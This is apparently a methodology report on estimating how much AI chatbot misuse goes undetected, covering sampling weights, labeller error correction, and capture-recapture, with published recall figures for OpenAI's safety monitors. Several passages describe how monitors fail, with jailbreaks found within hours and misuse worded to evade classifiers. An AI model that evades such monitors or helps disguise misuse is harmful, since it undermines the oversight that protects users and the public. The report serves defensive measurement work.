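With a weight of 1,000, reviewers find about 70 times as many cases as with no weighting, but the estimate is much less reliable. Nearly all of those cases come from the top 1%, where the auditor already has a good estimate. Only 9,000 reviews remain for the other 99 million conversations, so a single case found among them would add about 11,000 to the estimated total.

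Liu derives the best weight for each score, which is proportional to the square root of the prevalence at that score. Misuse is about 297 times as common in the top 1% as in the rest, so the top 1% should get about 17 times the weight (the square root of 297). In practice, the auditor has to estimate these prevalences from earlier audits.

Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and samples of 10,000. Weighting in proportion to the score made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Weighting by the square of the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Weighting by the fourth power produced a sample in which 20% of items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with proportional weighting, or about 1.6 times as wide as with no score.

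The reason is that a few items with very low chances of selection dominated each estimate. Pinterest watches for this with a measure called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

where a is the amount each reviewed item counts for. Ten items that count equally have an effective sample size of 10. If one of them counts for 91 and the other nine for 1 each, it is 10,000 / 8,290, or about 1.2. With the fourth power, the simulated sample of 10,000 had an effective size of only about 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend the weakest weighting that still finds enough violations.

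A poor score does less damage than overly strong weighting. Making the score worse at telling violations from other content left the average estimate within 0.3% of the truth, but widened the interval by 27% when the decline was moderate and by 63% when it was severe.

### Missed misuse with low scores

Weighting helps least with misuse that the scoring model gives a low score. In the design with 50,000 reviews in each part, reviewers would find about 150 cases in the top 1%, which gives an estimate of about 2,500 to 3,500 cases there. In the other 99%, they would have a 60% chance of finding no misuse and a 31% chance of finding exactly one case.

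If they find none, the rule of three still allows about 5,900 missed cases in the rest. The detection rate could then be anywhere from about 40%, if the rest contains 5,900 missed cases, to 67%, if it contains none. The weighted sample shows that the system misses at least a few thousand cases, which the unweighted sample could not, but it puts only a loose upper limit on the total.

An auditor who used the usual shortcut formula would not notice the problem. With 150 cases in the top 1% and none elsewhere, the formula gives 3,000 missed cases plus or minus 480, a range that excludes the true number, 4,000. Liu saw a milder version in a simulation of 1,000 videos, where the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the sample had no violations from the low-risk group. YouTube uses intervals that allow for the violations a sample may have missed.

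Choosing part of the sample without using the score gives some protection. Liu suggests reserving between 10% and 50% of the reviews for this. If an auditor using the weight of 1,000 reserved a fifth, a case outside the top 1% would add about 3,700 to the estimate instead of 11,000. A tiny floor like Pinterest's ε protects less. It was one millionth in the simulation, so a sample of 10,000 would almost never include a violation from a group whose scores were all near zero.

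The low-scoring part may also grow over time because, as Liu points out, people who want to break the rules may shift towards content that is hard for the classifier to detect. An audit that used last year's scores to choose where to look could then review too little of the content they have moved to. For the same reason, a score from a different model is probably more useful than one from the original classifier, which did not flag any of these conversations.

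More reviews improve the estimate only slowly. To estimate the number of low-scoring cases (1,000) to within 50%, reviewers would need to find about 15 of them, which would take roughly 1.5 million reviews.

### Misuse concentrated in a few accounts

A few people can produce a large share of a platform's traffic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) estimated that 2% of users produced over 80% of the fiction conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Automated tools had marked 35% of those conversations as toxic. Misuse may well be just as concentrated, though these figures don't measure it.

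If the auditor samples individual conversations at random, the margin of error for that month's prevalence doesn't depend on how many accounts the misuse came from. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 10 cases on average, whether 10,000 accounts committed one each or one account committed all 10,000.

Sampling whole accounts gives reviewers more context, but the sample is more likely to miss misuse that is concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose the platform has 10 million accounts with 10 conversations each, and reviewers read everything from 10,000 random accounts, again 100,000 conversations in total. If 10,000 accounts each had one case of misuse, the sample would contain about 10 of them, much like a sample of individual conversations. But if the same 10,000 cases came from 1,000 accounts that used the platform only for misuse, the sample would contain one of those accounts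 on average, and 37% of samples would contain none. A sample with none would leave an upper limit of 30,000 cases, the same as finding none in 10,000 individually sampled conversations.

On the other hand, a sample of conversations gives a misleading picture of accounts. Suppose 50 accounts commit 100 cases each and another 5,000 commit one each. Half of the cases in the sample will come from the 50 heavy users, who are only 1% of the people misusing the platform. To estimate the number of accounts, the auditor has to divide each case by the number of cases its account committed. If a sample of 100,000 contains five cases from each group, and each case stands for 1,000, the estimate is

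(5 × 1,000 / 100) + (5 × 1,000 / 1) = 50 + 5,000 = 5,050 accounts

This requires reviewers to read those accounts' other conversations, which intrudes further on users' privacy. To estimate a related quantity, the number of users who see violating content, Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then some of each user's views, but they leave the details to future work.

The detection rate for accounts can also differ from the rate for conversations. If the system catches 60% of conversations involving misuse, and each detection is independent, it will flag at least one conversation from 99% of the accounts that have five. But the detections may not be independent, because someone who has found a wording that the classifier misses can use it all five times.

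Because misuse is concentrated among a few users, it is also risky to apply one month's result to the next. If the 50 heavy users leave, prevalence falls by half. A plain random sample of 100,000 would then contain about five cases instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

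## Correcting for mistakes in the labels

The audit figures so far assume that reviewers label every conversation correctly. In practice, reviewers, whether people or AI models, sometimes mark innocent conversations as misuse and sometimes miss real misuse. As with the flagging system, false positives are the bigger problem, because innocent conversations vastly outnumber misuse. Even labels that are 99.9% accurate can produce an estimate of misuse more than ten times too high.

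### Why false positives do so much damage

A labeller has its own sensitivity, r, and its own false positive rate, f, separate from those of the flagging system. (Medical studies usually give the specificity, which is 1 − f.) If a share p of all conversations is misuse, the labeller correctly marks r × p of them and wrongly marks f × (1 − p), so

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a labeller with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1% reads 100,000 random conversations from the example platform. On average the sample contains 10 cases of misuse, and the labeller finds 9. It also marks 0.1% of the 99,990 innocent conversations, which adds 100 false positives. The measured rate is 109 in 100,000, or 0.109%, when the true rate is 0.01%.

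Missed misuse matters much less than false positives. If the labeller found only half of the cases, the measured rate would fall from 0.109% to 0.105%. Dobi and colleagues, who run Pinterest's measurement system, note that for rare violations in general, missed cases can lower an estimate by no more than the share missed, while false positives can raise it without limit. With the original values of r and f, the two kinds of error cancel out when about 1% of conversations are misuse, and below that the measured rate is too high.

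These mistakes distort the detection rate even more. In the audit of 2,000 flagged and 100,000 unflagged conversations, this labeller would mark about 104 of the unflagged ones as misuse, although only 4 of them are. Each stands for about 1,000 conversations, so the provider would estimate that its flagging system had missed 104,000 cases and caught only 5% of misuse, when the true detection rate is 60%.

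### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.109% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.01%, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in f causes a large relative error in the answer.

| Assumed f | Corrected prevalence | Cases in the month |
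|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.021% | 21,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.010% | 10,000 |
| 0.11% | −0.001% | below zero |

To know f to within 0.01 percentage points, the provider would have to run the labeller on about

1.96² × f × (1 − f) / 0.0001² = 384,000

conversations that it already knew to be innocent. The next table shows how much each source of uncertainty adds to the margin of error when the true prevalence is 0.010%.

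| Source of uncertainty | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chance in which 100,000 conversations the audit sampled | ±0.023 |
| f, measured on 10,000 innocent conversations | ±0.069 |
| f, measured on 384,000 innocent conversations | ±0.011 |
| r, measured on 100 cases of misuse | ±0.0007 |

The value in the first row is already more than twice the prevalence, because the number of false positives varies by chance from one sample to the next. Even if the provider knew f exactly, this audit could not rule out zero misuse. Uncertainty about r hardly matters, so Dobi and colleagues spend most of their checking effort on content that breaks no rule.

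### The Santa Clara antibody study

In April 2020, this arithmetic was at the centre of a public dispute about how many people had caught COVID-19. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, tested 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive for antibodies. The researchers weighted the results to match the county's mix of postcodes, sexes and ethnic groups, which raised the figure to 2.8%. They then corrected for test errors under three sets of assumptions and got estimates between 2.5% and 4.2%.

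That meant 48,000 to 81,000 infections in a county with 956 confirmed cases, or 50 to 85 times as many. It also implied an infection fatality ratio of only 0.12% to 0.2%.

These figures depended heavily on the test's false positive rate. The manufacturer had tried the test on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic, and 2 came out positive. Stanford researchers tried it on another 30, and none were positive. Two errors in 401 is a rate of 0.5%, which would produce about 17 false positives among 3,330 people. But with so few samples, the 95% interval for the false positive rate ran from 0.1% to 1.7%. At 1.5%, false positives alone would account for all 50 positive tests.

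Bendavid and colleagues warned that their estimate would fall below 1% if the test's specificity was less than 97.9%. That threshold was too low because they calculated it from the weighted figure of 2.8%. Weighting had turned 50 positives into the equivalent of 94, and *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) notes that weighting before correcting for test errors can understate the uncertainty. A specificity of 98.5% would have been low enough for false positives to account for all 50 people who actually tested positive.

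Bendavid and colleagues revised their paper within two weeks. They now had 13 sets of known negatives, 3,324 samples in all, which again gave a false positive rate of 0.5% but narrowed the interval to between 0.3% and 0.8%. Their weighted estimate of prevalence stayed at 2.8%, with a wider interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. This implied 55 times as many infections as confirmed cases, with a range from 26 to 95. Without the demographic weighting, the estimate was 1.2%, or about 24 times the confirmed cases.

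The revision pooled the 13 sets, which is valid only if the test had the same error rate in all of them. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, argued that the data did not fit this assumption. They treated prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknown and worked out which combinations were plausible given all the test results. The resulting estimate of prevalence reflects the uncertainty about the test and can't be negative.

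Using the data from the first version of the study, they got a 95% interval from 0% to 1.8%. With the revised data, and with error rates that could differ between sets of samples, the interval depended on how much variation they allowed. If they allowed a lot, it stretched up to 16%, because only three sets of samples measured sensitivity and the model could not rule out a test that missed most infections. When they assumed that the variation was modest, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. (None of these intervals includes the demographic weighting, which could raise them.)

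Gelman and Carpenter thought the data were compatible with 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case and also with almost no infections, so the study could not support the original claim, though they did not conclude that the claim was false. More elaborate models don't necessarily solve the problem. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) warns that adjusting for participants' characteristics can itself bias a prevalence estimate if the model constrains those adjustments too weakly.

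False positives are a bigger problem for an audit of AI misuse than they were for the Santa Clara study. At the false positive rate that team assumed, about a third of their positives were false, but the same rate would make 92% of positives false on the example platform.

### Having people check every positive

The simplest remedy is for people to review everything the labeller marks as misuse. On the example platform, they would read 109 conversations instead of 100,000. If they reject all 100 false positives, 9 cases remain, and the estimate is 0.009%, with a 95% interval from 0.004% to 0.017%. This is nearly as good as perfect labels for the whole sample. The provider also doesn't need to know f in advance, because the reviewers have found the false positives in this sample.

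The reviewers have to be good at judging hard cases. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are usually close to breaking the policy. If the reviewers mistakenly confirmed 5 of the 100 false positives, the estimate would rise to 0.014%.

Reviewers may also defer to the model if they know what it decided. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort 6,639 AI security incidents into categories. Their human reviewer first judged each incident from its text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The check mattered because the share of correct model labels ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. In a misuse audit, the provider could mix in some conversations that the model had cleared, so that reviewers can't assume that every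 conversation is a suspected case.

Checking the positives doesn't find misuse that the labeller missed. In the example, the tenth case is among the 99,891 conversations that the labeller labelled innocent. Dividing the 9 confirmed cases by 0.9 gives the right total, but only because we know that r is 0.9. A provider could estimate r from flagged conversations, where misuse is more common. The 2,000 flagged conversations in the earlier audit contain about 240 cases, enough to measure r to within 4 percentage points. However, the flagging system caught those cases, and the ones it missed may be harder for the labeller too.

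### Measuring error rates on the right conversations

A labeller's false positive rate depends on the mix of conversations it labels. Suppose it wrongly marks 5% of innocent conversations about computer security or violent fiction but only 0.05% of all others, and that these two topics make up 1% of traffic. Its overall false positive rate is then about 0.1%. A test set with equal numbers from each group would give 2.5%, which is 25 times too high, and a test set with neither topic would give 0.05%, which is half the true rate.

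For this reason, Dobi and colleagues measure r and f on a random part of the audit sample itself and apply the same weights to it. Each kind of content then counts in proportion to how often it appears on the platform.

Collections of difficult examples, often called gold sets, are useful for comparing labellers but can't be used to estimate f. On one of Pinterest's gold sets, a language model's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable items. If people made that many mistakes on ordinary traffic, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain at least 2,700 false positives. They probably make far fewer, because most ordinary conversations are easy to judge.

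Pinterest doesn't routinely apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to its published rate. Its rule is to correct when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. Below those levels, the correction would add noise and change the rate little.

On the example platform, f is 92% of the measured rate, so the rule requires a correction. But the correction is least reliable when f makes up so much of the measured rate. To get f below a tenth of the measured rate, the labeller could make only about one false positive per 100,000 innocent conversations.

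False positives inflate estimates of low rates, so Dobi and colleagues also check any sudden rise before accepting it as real. They relabel the same items and send the ones that affect the estimate most to experts.

### Language models as labellers

Language models make large audits affordable, but different models make different mistakes. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer on the same gold set. GPT-5.4 found 8 percentage points less of the violating content than the reviewer and had the lower false positive rate mentioned above. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more, but its false positive rate was 3.3 points higher. If a provider switched from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its measured misuse rate could jump even if its users behaved the same way. A majority vote of three models came closer to human performance, though it still found 5 points less than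 the reviewer.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows how much correction can matter even when the thing being measured is fairly common. The study used a small language model to look for signs of problems such as drug abuse in 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model labelled each passage five times. Its labels were consistent when it found no evidence, but when it found some, its ratings of how strong the evidence was often varied. It found signs of drug abuse in 12.8% of incidents.

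People then reviewed 250 passages and found that the model had treated single instances of drug use as long-term problems and had sometimes confused alcohol with drugs. Relins and Birks calculated how often reviewers had changed each kind of label, applied those rates to all the passages, and repeated the process 10,000 times with different resamples of the reviews. The estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. In contrast, correction raised the share of incidents with strong evidence of mental illness from 12.1% to 17.1%.

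The interval for drug abuse is probably a little too narrow. Reviewers checked 166 passages where the model had found no evidence, and they found no missed cases. Resampling those reviews can never produce a missed case, so the simulation sets the risk of one to zero. By the rule of three, up to 1.8% of such passages could contain evidence that the model missed. That would add only a point or two to an estimate of 5.0%, but 1.8% is 180 times the prevalence of misuse on the example platform.

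Relins and Birks also checked whether flags from police control-room staff could serve as the correct answers. The model labelled 121 of the 358 incidents that staff had flagged for mental illness as showing no evidence of it, and labelled 220 incidents that staff had not flagged as showing strong evidence. Reviewers checked a sample of 57 of the model's "strong evidence" labels for mental illness and agreed with all of them. The researchers concluded that the staff's flags were too inconsistent to test the model against. An AI provider that tested its labeller against its own past flags would have a similar problem.

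An estimate can remain very uncertain after correction for labelling mistakes. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, used language models to judge how often other models gave authoritarian answers, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula under another name. Once they allowed for uncertainty about the judges' error rates, the interval for one model's rate ran from 33% to 100%.

### Prediction-powered inference

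Another approach is to have a model label everything and use a small human-checked sample to measure how far off its total is. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. With labels of 1 for misuse and 0 for innocent, the estimate is

model's rate on all conversations + average of (human label − model label) in the checked sample

If people correctly label a random sample, this estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the model is. It doesn't require knowing r or f, because the second term measures their combined effect.

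Suppose the model labels all 100 million conversations on the example platform and marks 0.109% as positive. In a random sample of 10,000, people would typically reject about 10 of the model's positives, so the average difference between the human and model labels is about −0.1 percentage points and the corrected estimate is about 0.01%. The standard error of that estimate is 0.032 percentage points, about three times the 0.010 points the provider would get by using the 10,000 human labels alone.

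The model makes the estimate worse here because its mistakes are ten times as common as misuse, so correcting them adds more noise than its labels remove. Giving the model less weight would avoid this, but would narrow the interval by only about 4%. The method becomes useful when the model's mistakes are rarer than misuse. With one false positive per 100,000 innocent conversations, it would cut the standard error by more than half.

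People could also check more of the model's positives and weight the results accordingly. This would soon give a good estimate of how many of the 109,000 positives were real, but would reveal little about the other 99.9 million conversations. Even if people checked 8,000 of those and found no misuse, the model could still have missed up to about 37,000 cases. The labeller is in effect a second flagging system, and the provider doesn't know its detection rate either.

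### What can be said when the error rates are unknown

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved that a provider would learn nothing about prevalence from language models' labels if it had no outside evidence of their accuracy. Any figure from 0% to 100% would fit the labels, however many models the provider used and however often it prompted them, because the labels might have no connection with the truth. Assuming that misuse gets at least as many "misuse" votes as innocent conversations do would not narrow this range, since the two could get equally many.

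A minimum level of accuracy is enough to give a range. If sensitivity is at least a, specificity is at least b, and the measured rate is m, then

(m + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ m / a

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The upper limit assumes that every positive is correct and that the labeller missed as much as a allows. The lower limit assumes that it missed nothing and made as many false positives as b allows.

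Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had already judged toxic. The best of three older models marked 56.2% as toxic. With cautious estimates of that model's accuracy, the formula gave a range of 46.8% to 74.4% for the true rate.

When misuse is rare, the lower limit on its prevalence is usually zero. On the example platform, if the labeller has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 99.8%, a measured rate of 0.109% means a prevalence between 0% and 0.136%. The range is much more useful once people have checked the positives and removed the false ones. The measured rate then falls to 0.009%, so prevalence must be at least that high, and if the labeller finds at least half of all misuse, prevalence is at most 0.018%. To set this upper limit, the provider needs only a rough minimum for sensitivity, which is much easier to defend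 than an exact figure. Sampling error would widen the range.

Using several models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The three models that Chen and colleagues used missed 20%, 34% and 66% of toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed 4.5% of toxic responses, but all three missed 14.2%. All three also wrongly marked 4.3% of acceptable responses as toxic, about 16 times the share expected from independent errors. Models from different companies can share training data, and some learn from the outputs of others, so three votes that a conversation is innocent are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

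### When experts disagree

All of these corrections assume that someone can correctly label at least some conversations. For misuse, the correct label is usually the decision of an expert or a panel, and experts don't always agree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI's work on mental-health conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In the toxicity data, three human annotators each found 79% to 86% of the responses that experts judged toxic, and wrongly marked 7% to 20% of the rest as toxic.

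Overall agreement can hide this problem when misuse is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100,000 conversations and each marks 10 as misuse, but they have only 5 of those in common. They agree on 99.99% of conversations. Yet estimated prevalence is 0.005% if both reviewers must mark a conversation and 0.015% if one is enough, a threefold difference. A better measure is how often a second reviewer agrees with the first reviewer's misuse labels, which here is half the time.

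A majority vote helps when reviewers disagree because one of them was tired or misread something. On the Pinterest gold set, a majority vote of three reviewers found 3.3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and its false positive rate was 1.9 points lower. Voting doesn't help when the policy is vague, because a different panel might split the other way, or when the text leaves out the user's purpose, because every reviewer lacks the same information.

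The example platform's definition partly addresses this by requiring specific evidence of misuse and keeping a separate category for unclear cases. The labeller's r and f describe how well it reproduces a particular panel's decisions under that definition. A provider that changes the panel or its instructions should have both the old and new panels label some of the same conversations. Otherwise, a switch to a stricter panel could look like an increase in misuse. Publishing the range between the estimate that counts only cases where all reviewers agreed there was misuse and the estimate that counts cases where at least one reviewer thought so would also show how much depends on judgement.

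### When the labeller misses what the flagging system missed

The audit is supposed to find misuse that the flagging system missed. If the labeller tends to miss the same kinds of misuse, the audit will undercount them, and the flagging system will seem to catch a larger share of misuse than it does.

Suppose people check all of the labeller's positives, so that only missed cases matter. The labeller recognises 90% of the 6,000 cases the system flagged, which gives an estimate of 5,400. The table shows the effect of the labeller recognising fewer of the 4,000 cases the system did not flag.

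| Labeller's sensitivity on unflagged misuse | Missed cases it would estimate | Estimated total misuse | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,600 | 9,000 | 60% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 7,400 | 73% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 6,400 | 84% |
| 0% | 0 | 5,400 | 100% |

If the labeller is equally likely to recognise flagged and unflagged misuse, its mistakes cancel out and the estimated detection rate is correct. Otherwise, the estimated ratio of caught to missed cases equals the true ratio multiplied by the labeller's sensitivity on flagged misuse and divided by its sensitivity on unflagged misuse. Dividing every count by 0.9, the sensitivity the provider measured on flagged conversations, would raise the total but leave the error in the detection rate unchanged.

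This could easily happen if Anthropic, whose classifiers are Claude models, also used Claude as the labeller. Both could miss a request for malware that is worded to look like routine maintenance. Pinterest keeps its labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules, and an AI provider could go further by using another company's model. That should reduce the overlap, but the toxicity data suggest that some would remain.

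Human reviewers are less likely to share a classifier's weaknesses, as long as they don't know which conversations it flagged. But a provider can't afford to have people read everything, and if a model chooses which conversations they see, they may never see the misuse it misses. The provider can check directly for misuse that both the flagging system and the labeller missed by having people read a random sample of the conversations both cleared, though a small sample again couldn't rule out tens of thousands of missed cases.

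## Checking the estimate by other routes

If an audit finds few missed cases, there may have been few to find, or the labeller may have overlooked others. Five other methods can support or contradict the result. Each rests on its own assumption, so when one contradicts the audit, at least one assumption is wrong.

### Planting known misuse

The provider writes or collects conversations that clearly break its policy, sends them through the system from test accounts, and counts how many it flags. It then removes them from the month's log so they don't inflate the audit's count of misuse.

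Planting test cases takes little work because misuse doesn't have to be rare in a test set. If the true detection rate is 60%, 1,000 planted cases give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, while a random audit needs about 600,000 reviews for a margin of 10 points. Dividing the example platform's 6,000 correct flags by 0.6 then gives 10,000 cases of misuse.

The calculation works only if the system catches planted and real misuse equally often. Suppose 6,000 of the platform's cases are blatant and the system catches 90% of them, while the other 4,000 are disguised and it catches 15%. It then catches 6,000 of the 10,000 cases, or 60%. If 90% of the cases testers plant are blatant, the system will flag 82.5% of them, and the provider will conclude that it missed about 1,300 real cases when it missed 4,000.

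An audit can expose this error. If there were only 1,300 missed cases, reviewers reading 100,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 4% chance of finding four or more. If they do find four, the test set was probably too easy.

The provider can also use planted cases to test the audit. It takes some that its flagging system missed, adds them to the audit sample and checks whether the labeller recognises them. If the labeller doesn't, a low count from the audit is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

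### The recall that OpenAI publishes

OpenAI has published results from similar tests of its monitors on prepared examples. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for biological misuse. A fast classifier first identifies whether a message is about biology, and a reasoning model then classifies whether the content is dangerous.

The classifier's recall was 96.0% on examples that resembled ordinary traffic. The reasoning model's recall was 83.8% on a deliberately hard set that biology experts labelled by hand. That set included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. If the classifier also sends 96% of these hard cases to the reasoning model, the two stages together would catch about 80% of them.

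OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports another test of the same monitor. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 jailbreak reports, which fell into six groups. OpenAI checked ten examples from each group and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two turned out not to be violations, so the monitor caught every violation in the sample. But the 60 examples represent only six kinds of attack. If the monitor's success depends mainly on the kind of attack, the result amounts to six catches out of six, which is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 61%.

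The table adds figures from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Product | What OpenAI tested | Test cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology topic classifier | Examples resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology reasoning monitor | Earlier misses and borderline cases | 83.8% |
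| GPT-5, August 2025 | The same reasoning monitor | 60 jailbreak examples from outside testers | 96.7% |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Prompt and image checks together | 685 violating images | 96.1% |
| Images 2.0 with thinking, April 2026 | Prompt and image checks together | 464 violating images | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Whole biology monitor | Real, investigators' and synthetic cases | 94.8% |
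| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Whole cybersecurity monitor | Real, investigators' and synthetic cases | 80.6% |

The biology figures don't show that monitoring improved from 84% to 95%. The 84% figure covers only the second stage, on examples that OpenAI chose partly because an earlier monitor had missed them. The 95% figure covers the whole system on a different mix of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same kind of mix as the GPT-5.6 card. The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 describe a cybersecurity monitor but don't give its recall.

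The two image results show how much recall depends on which violating images are being tested. OpenAI used the same 3,112 prompts for both, repeating them in thinking mode to get enough violations. In thinking mode, the model more often turned a bad request into a harmless picture, so fewer violating images were left to catch. Recall on those images was nearly 9 percentage points lower, perhaps because they were subtler. Yet the share of all generated images that broke the rules and escaped both checks was almost the same, at 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

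### Why real misusers may be harder or easier to catch

OpenAI's recent test sets are more realistic because they include cases from real traffic. But someone had to find those cases first, so the sets can't include kinds of misuse that nobody has noticed.

Attackers can also keep trying until something works. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. It found more such jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A provider that retests only the old attacks will measure higher recall even if new attacks work as well as the old ones did.

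On the other hand, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see how it had labelled each message, which real attackers can't do. Many real misusers probably don't try to hide what they want. Recall could therefore be much lower on expert attacks than on ordinary misuse.

Results also depend on who decides what the system should catch. OpenAI's biology monitor had 94.8% recall on OpenAI's own cases. But when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, the model refused only 66.2% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, according to OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures measure different things, because SecureBio chose requests by its own standard and counted refusals as well as blocks. Still, a reader who saw only the 94.8% might expect an outside test to go much better than it did.

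Many companies publish less than this. Tech Policy Press notes that people choosing software to detect child sexual abuse material typically can't find out how well a product performs, including how often it misses AI-generated images.

### Comparing what two detectors catch

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two ways of detecting misuse.

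Suppose the example platform's flagging system has 6,000 confirmed cases, and a second source, such as tips from outside partners, has 500. If 300 cases are on both lists, the flagging system caught 60% of what the second source found. The estimated total is

total = n₁ × n₂ / overlap = 6,000 × 500 / 300 = 10,000

The method assumes that the second source is no more likely to find a case the system caught than one it missed. If the two tend to catch the same cases, and 400 appear in both, the estimate falls to 6,000 × 500 / 400 = 7,500. Sampling error would give a range of only about 7,200 to 7,800, so the estimate would look precise even though it was too low.

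This can happen even if neither detector influences the other. In the earlier example, the system catches 90% of blatant cases and 15% of disguised ones. If the second source finds 433 blatant cases and 67 disguised ones, about 390 + 10 = 400 will be on both lists. Estimating each group separately would give the correct totals, about 6,000 blatant cases and 4,000 disguised ones. But the provider would have to know to split the cases this way, and the estimate for disguised cases would rest on an overlap of just 10.

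Detectors that look for different things cause the opposite error. If one mostly finds fraud and the other mostly finds malware, they will catch few of the same cases and the estimate will be too high. An overlap of 150 cases would give an estimate of 20,000.

OpenAI's tests make it possible to try the method where the answer is known. The estimated number of cases that both detectors missed is

missed by both = (caught only by the first × caught only by the second) / caught by both

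For Images 2.0, the two detectors are a check on the prompt and a check on the image. For GPT-5.6, they are the monitor applied to the user's prompts and the monitor applied to the model's answers. OpenAI gives recall for each and a higher overall figure, which presumably counts anything the monitor caught in either place. The GPT-5.6 rows show cases per 1,000.

| Test | Only in the image or answer | Only in the prompt | In both | Missed, by the formula | Actually missed |
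|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 129 | 60 | 469 | 16.5 | 27 |
| Images 2.0 with thinking | 184 | 49 | 173 | 52 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6, biology | 71 | 51 | 826 | 4.4 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | 57 | 8 | 741 | 0.6 | 194 |

The formula does fairly well for images, where one check reads a request and the other looks at a picture. In standard mode, it gives a total of about 675 violating images, close to the 685 that OpenAI counted, though it still misses more than a third of the undetected ones. (The count of 685 comes from a grading model, so it leaves out any violation that the grader missed too.)

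For cybersecurity, the formula is wrong by a factor of about 300. The same monitor checked both the prompt and the answer, and when it missed an attack in the prompt, it rarely detected it in the answer. These two checks are clearly not independent, but a provider could make a milder version of the same mistake by comparing two classifiers built on the same model.

Epidemiologists and criminologists have long used capture-recapture to count people who avoid official attention. In 2014, the statistician Bernard Silverman applied it to overlapping lists of modern slavery victims in the UK, compiled by the police, charities and other bodies. The lists together held 2,744 victims, and he estimated that the true number was 10,000 to 13,000. Critics later argued that the lists did not meet the method's assumptions.

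Referrals are a common problem. Hayley Jones and colleagues showed in 2014 that estimates of the number of drug users can be seriously wrong when one service refers people to another, because the referral puts those people on both services' lists. Several statistical models could fit the same lists equally well and give very different totals. An AI provider would have this problem if its investigators started from its classifiers' flags and the provider treated their findings as a separate source.

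With only two lists, the provider can't test whether they are independent. A third list allows a partial check, because each pair should give roughly the same estimated total if the lists are independent. If the pairs disagree, some of the detectors are related, but all three could still be missing the same well-disguised cases even if the pairs agree.

### Running a newer detector over old logs

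A provider with a better detector can run it on any older logs it still has, have people check what it finds, and add the confirmed cases to the old count.

Suppose a newer detector finds 7,500 of the example platform's 10,000 cases, including 5,500 that the old system had already flagged. The other 2,000 are new. Added to the 6,000 the old system flagged, they bring the provider's known cases to 8,000. Prevalence was therefore at least 0.008%, and the old system's detection rate was at most 6,000 / 8,000, or 75%.

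The provider can check a random sample of the new flags instead of all of them. If the newer detector marks 60,000 conversations that the old system passed, reviewers can read 3,000 chosen at random. If they find 100 cases of misuse, the estimate for all 60,000 conversations is about 2,000 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

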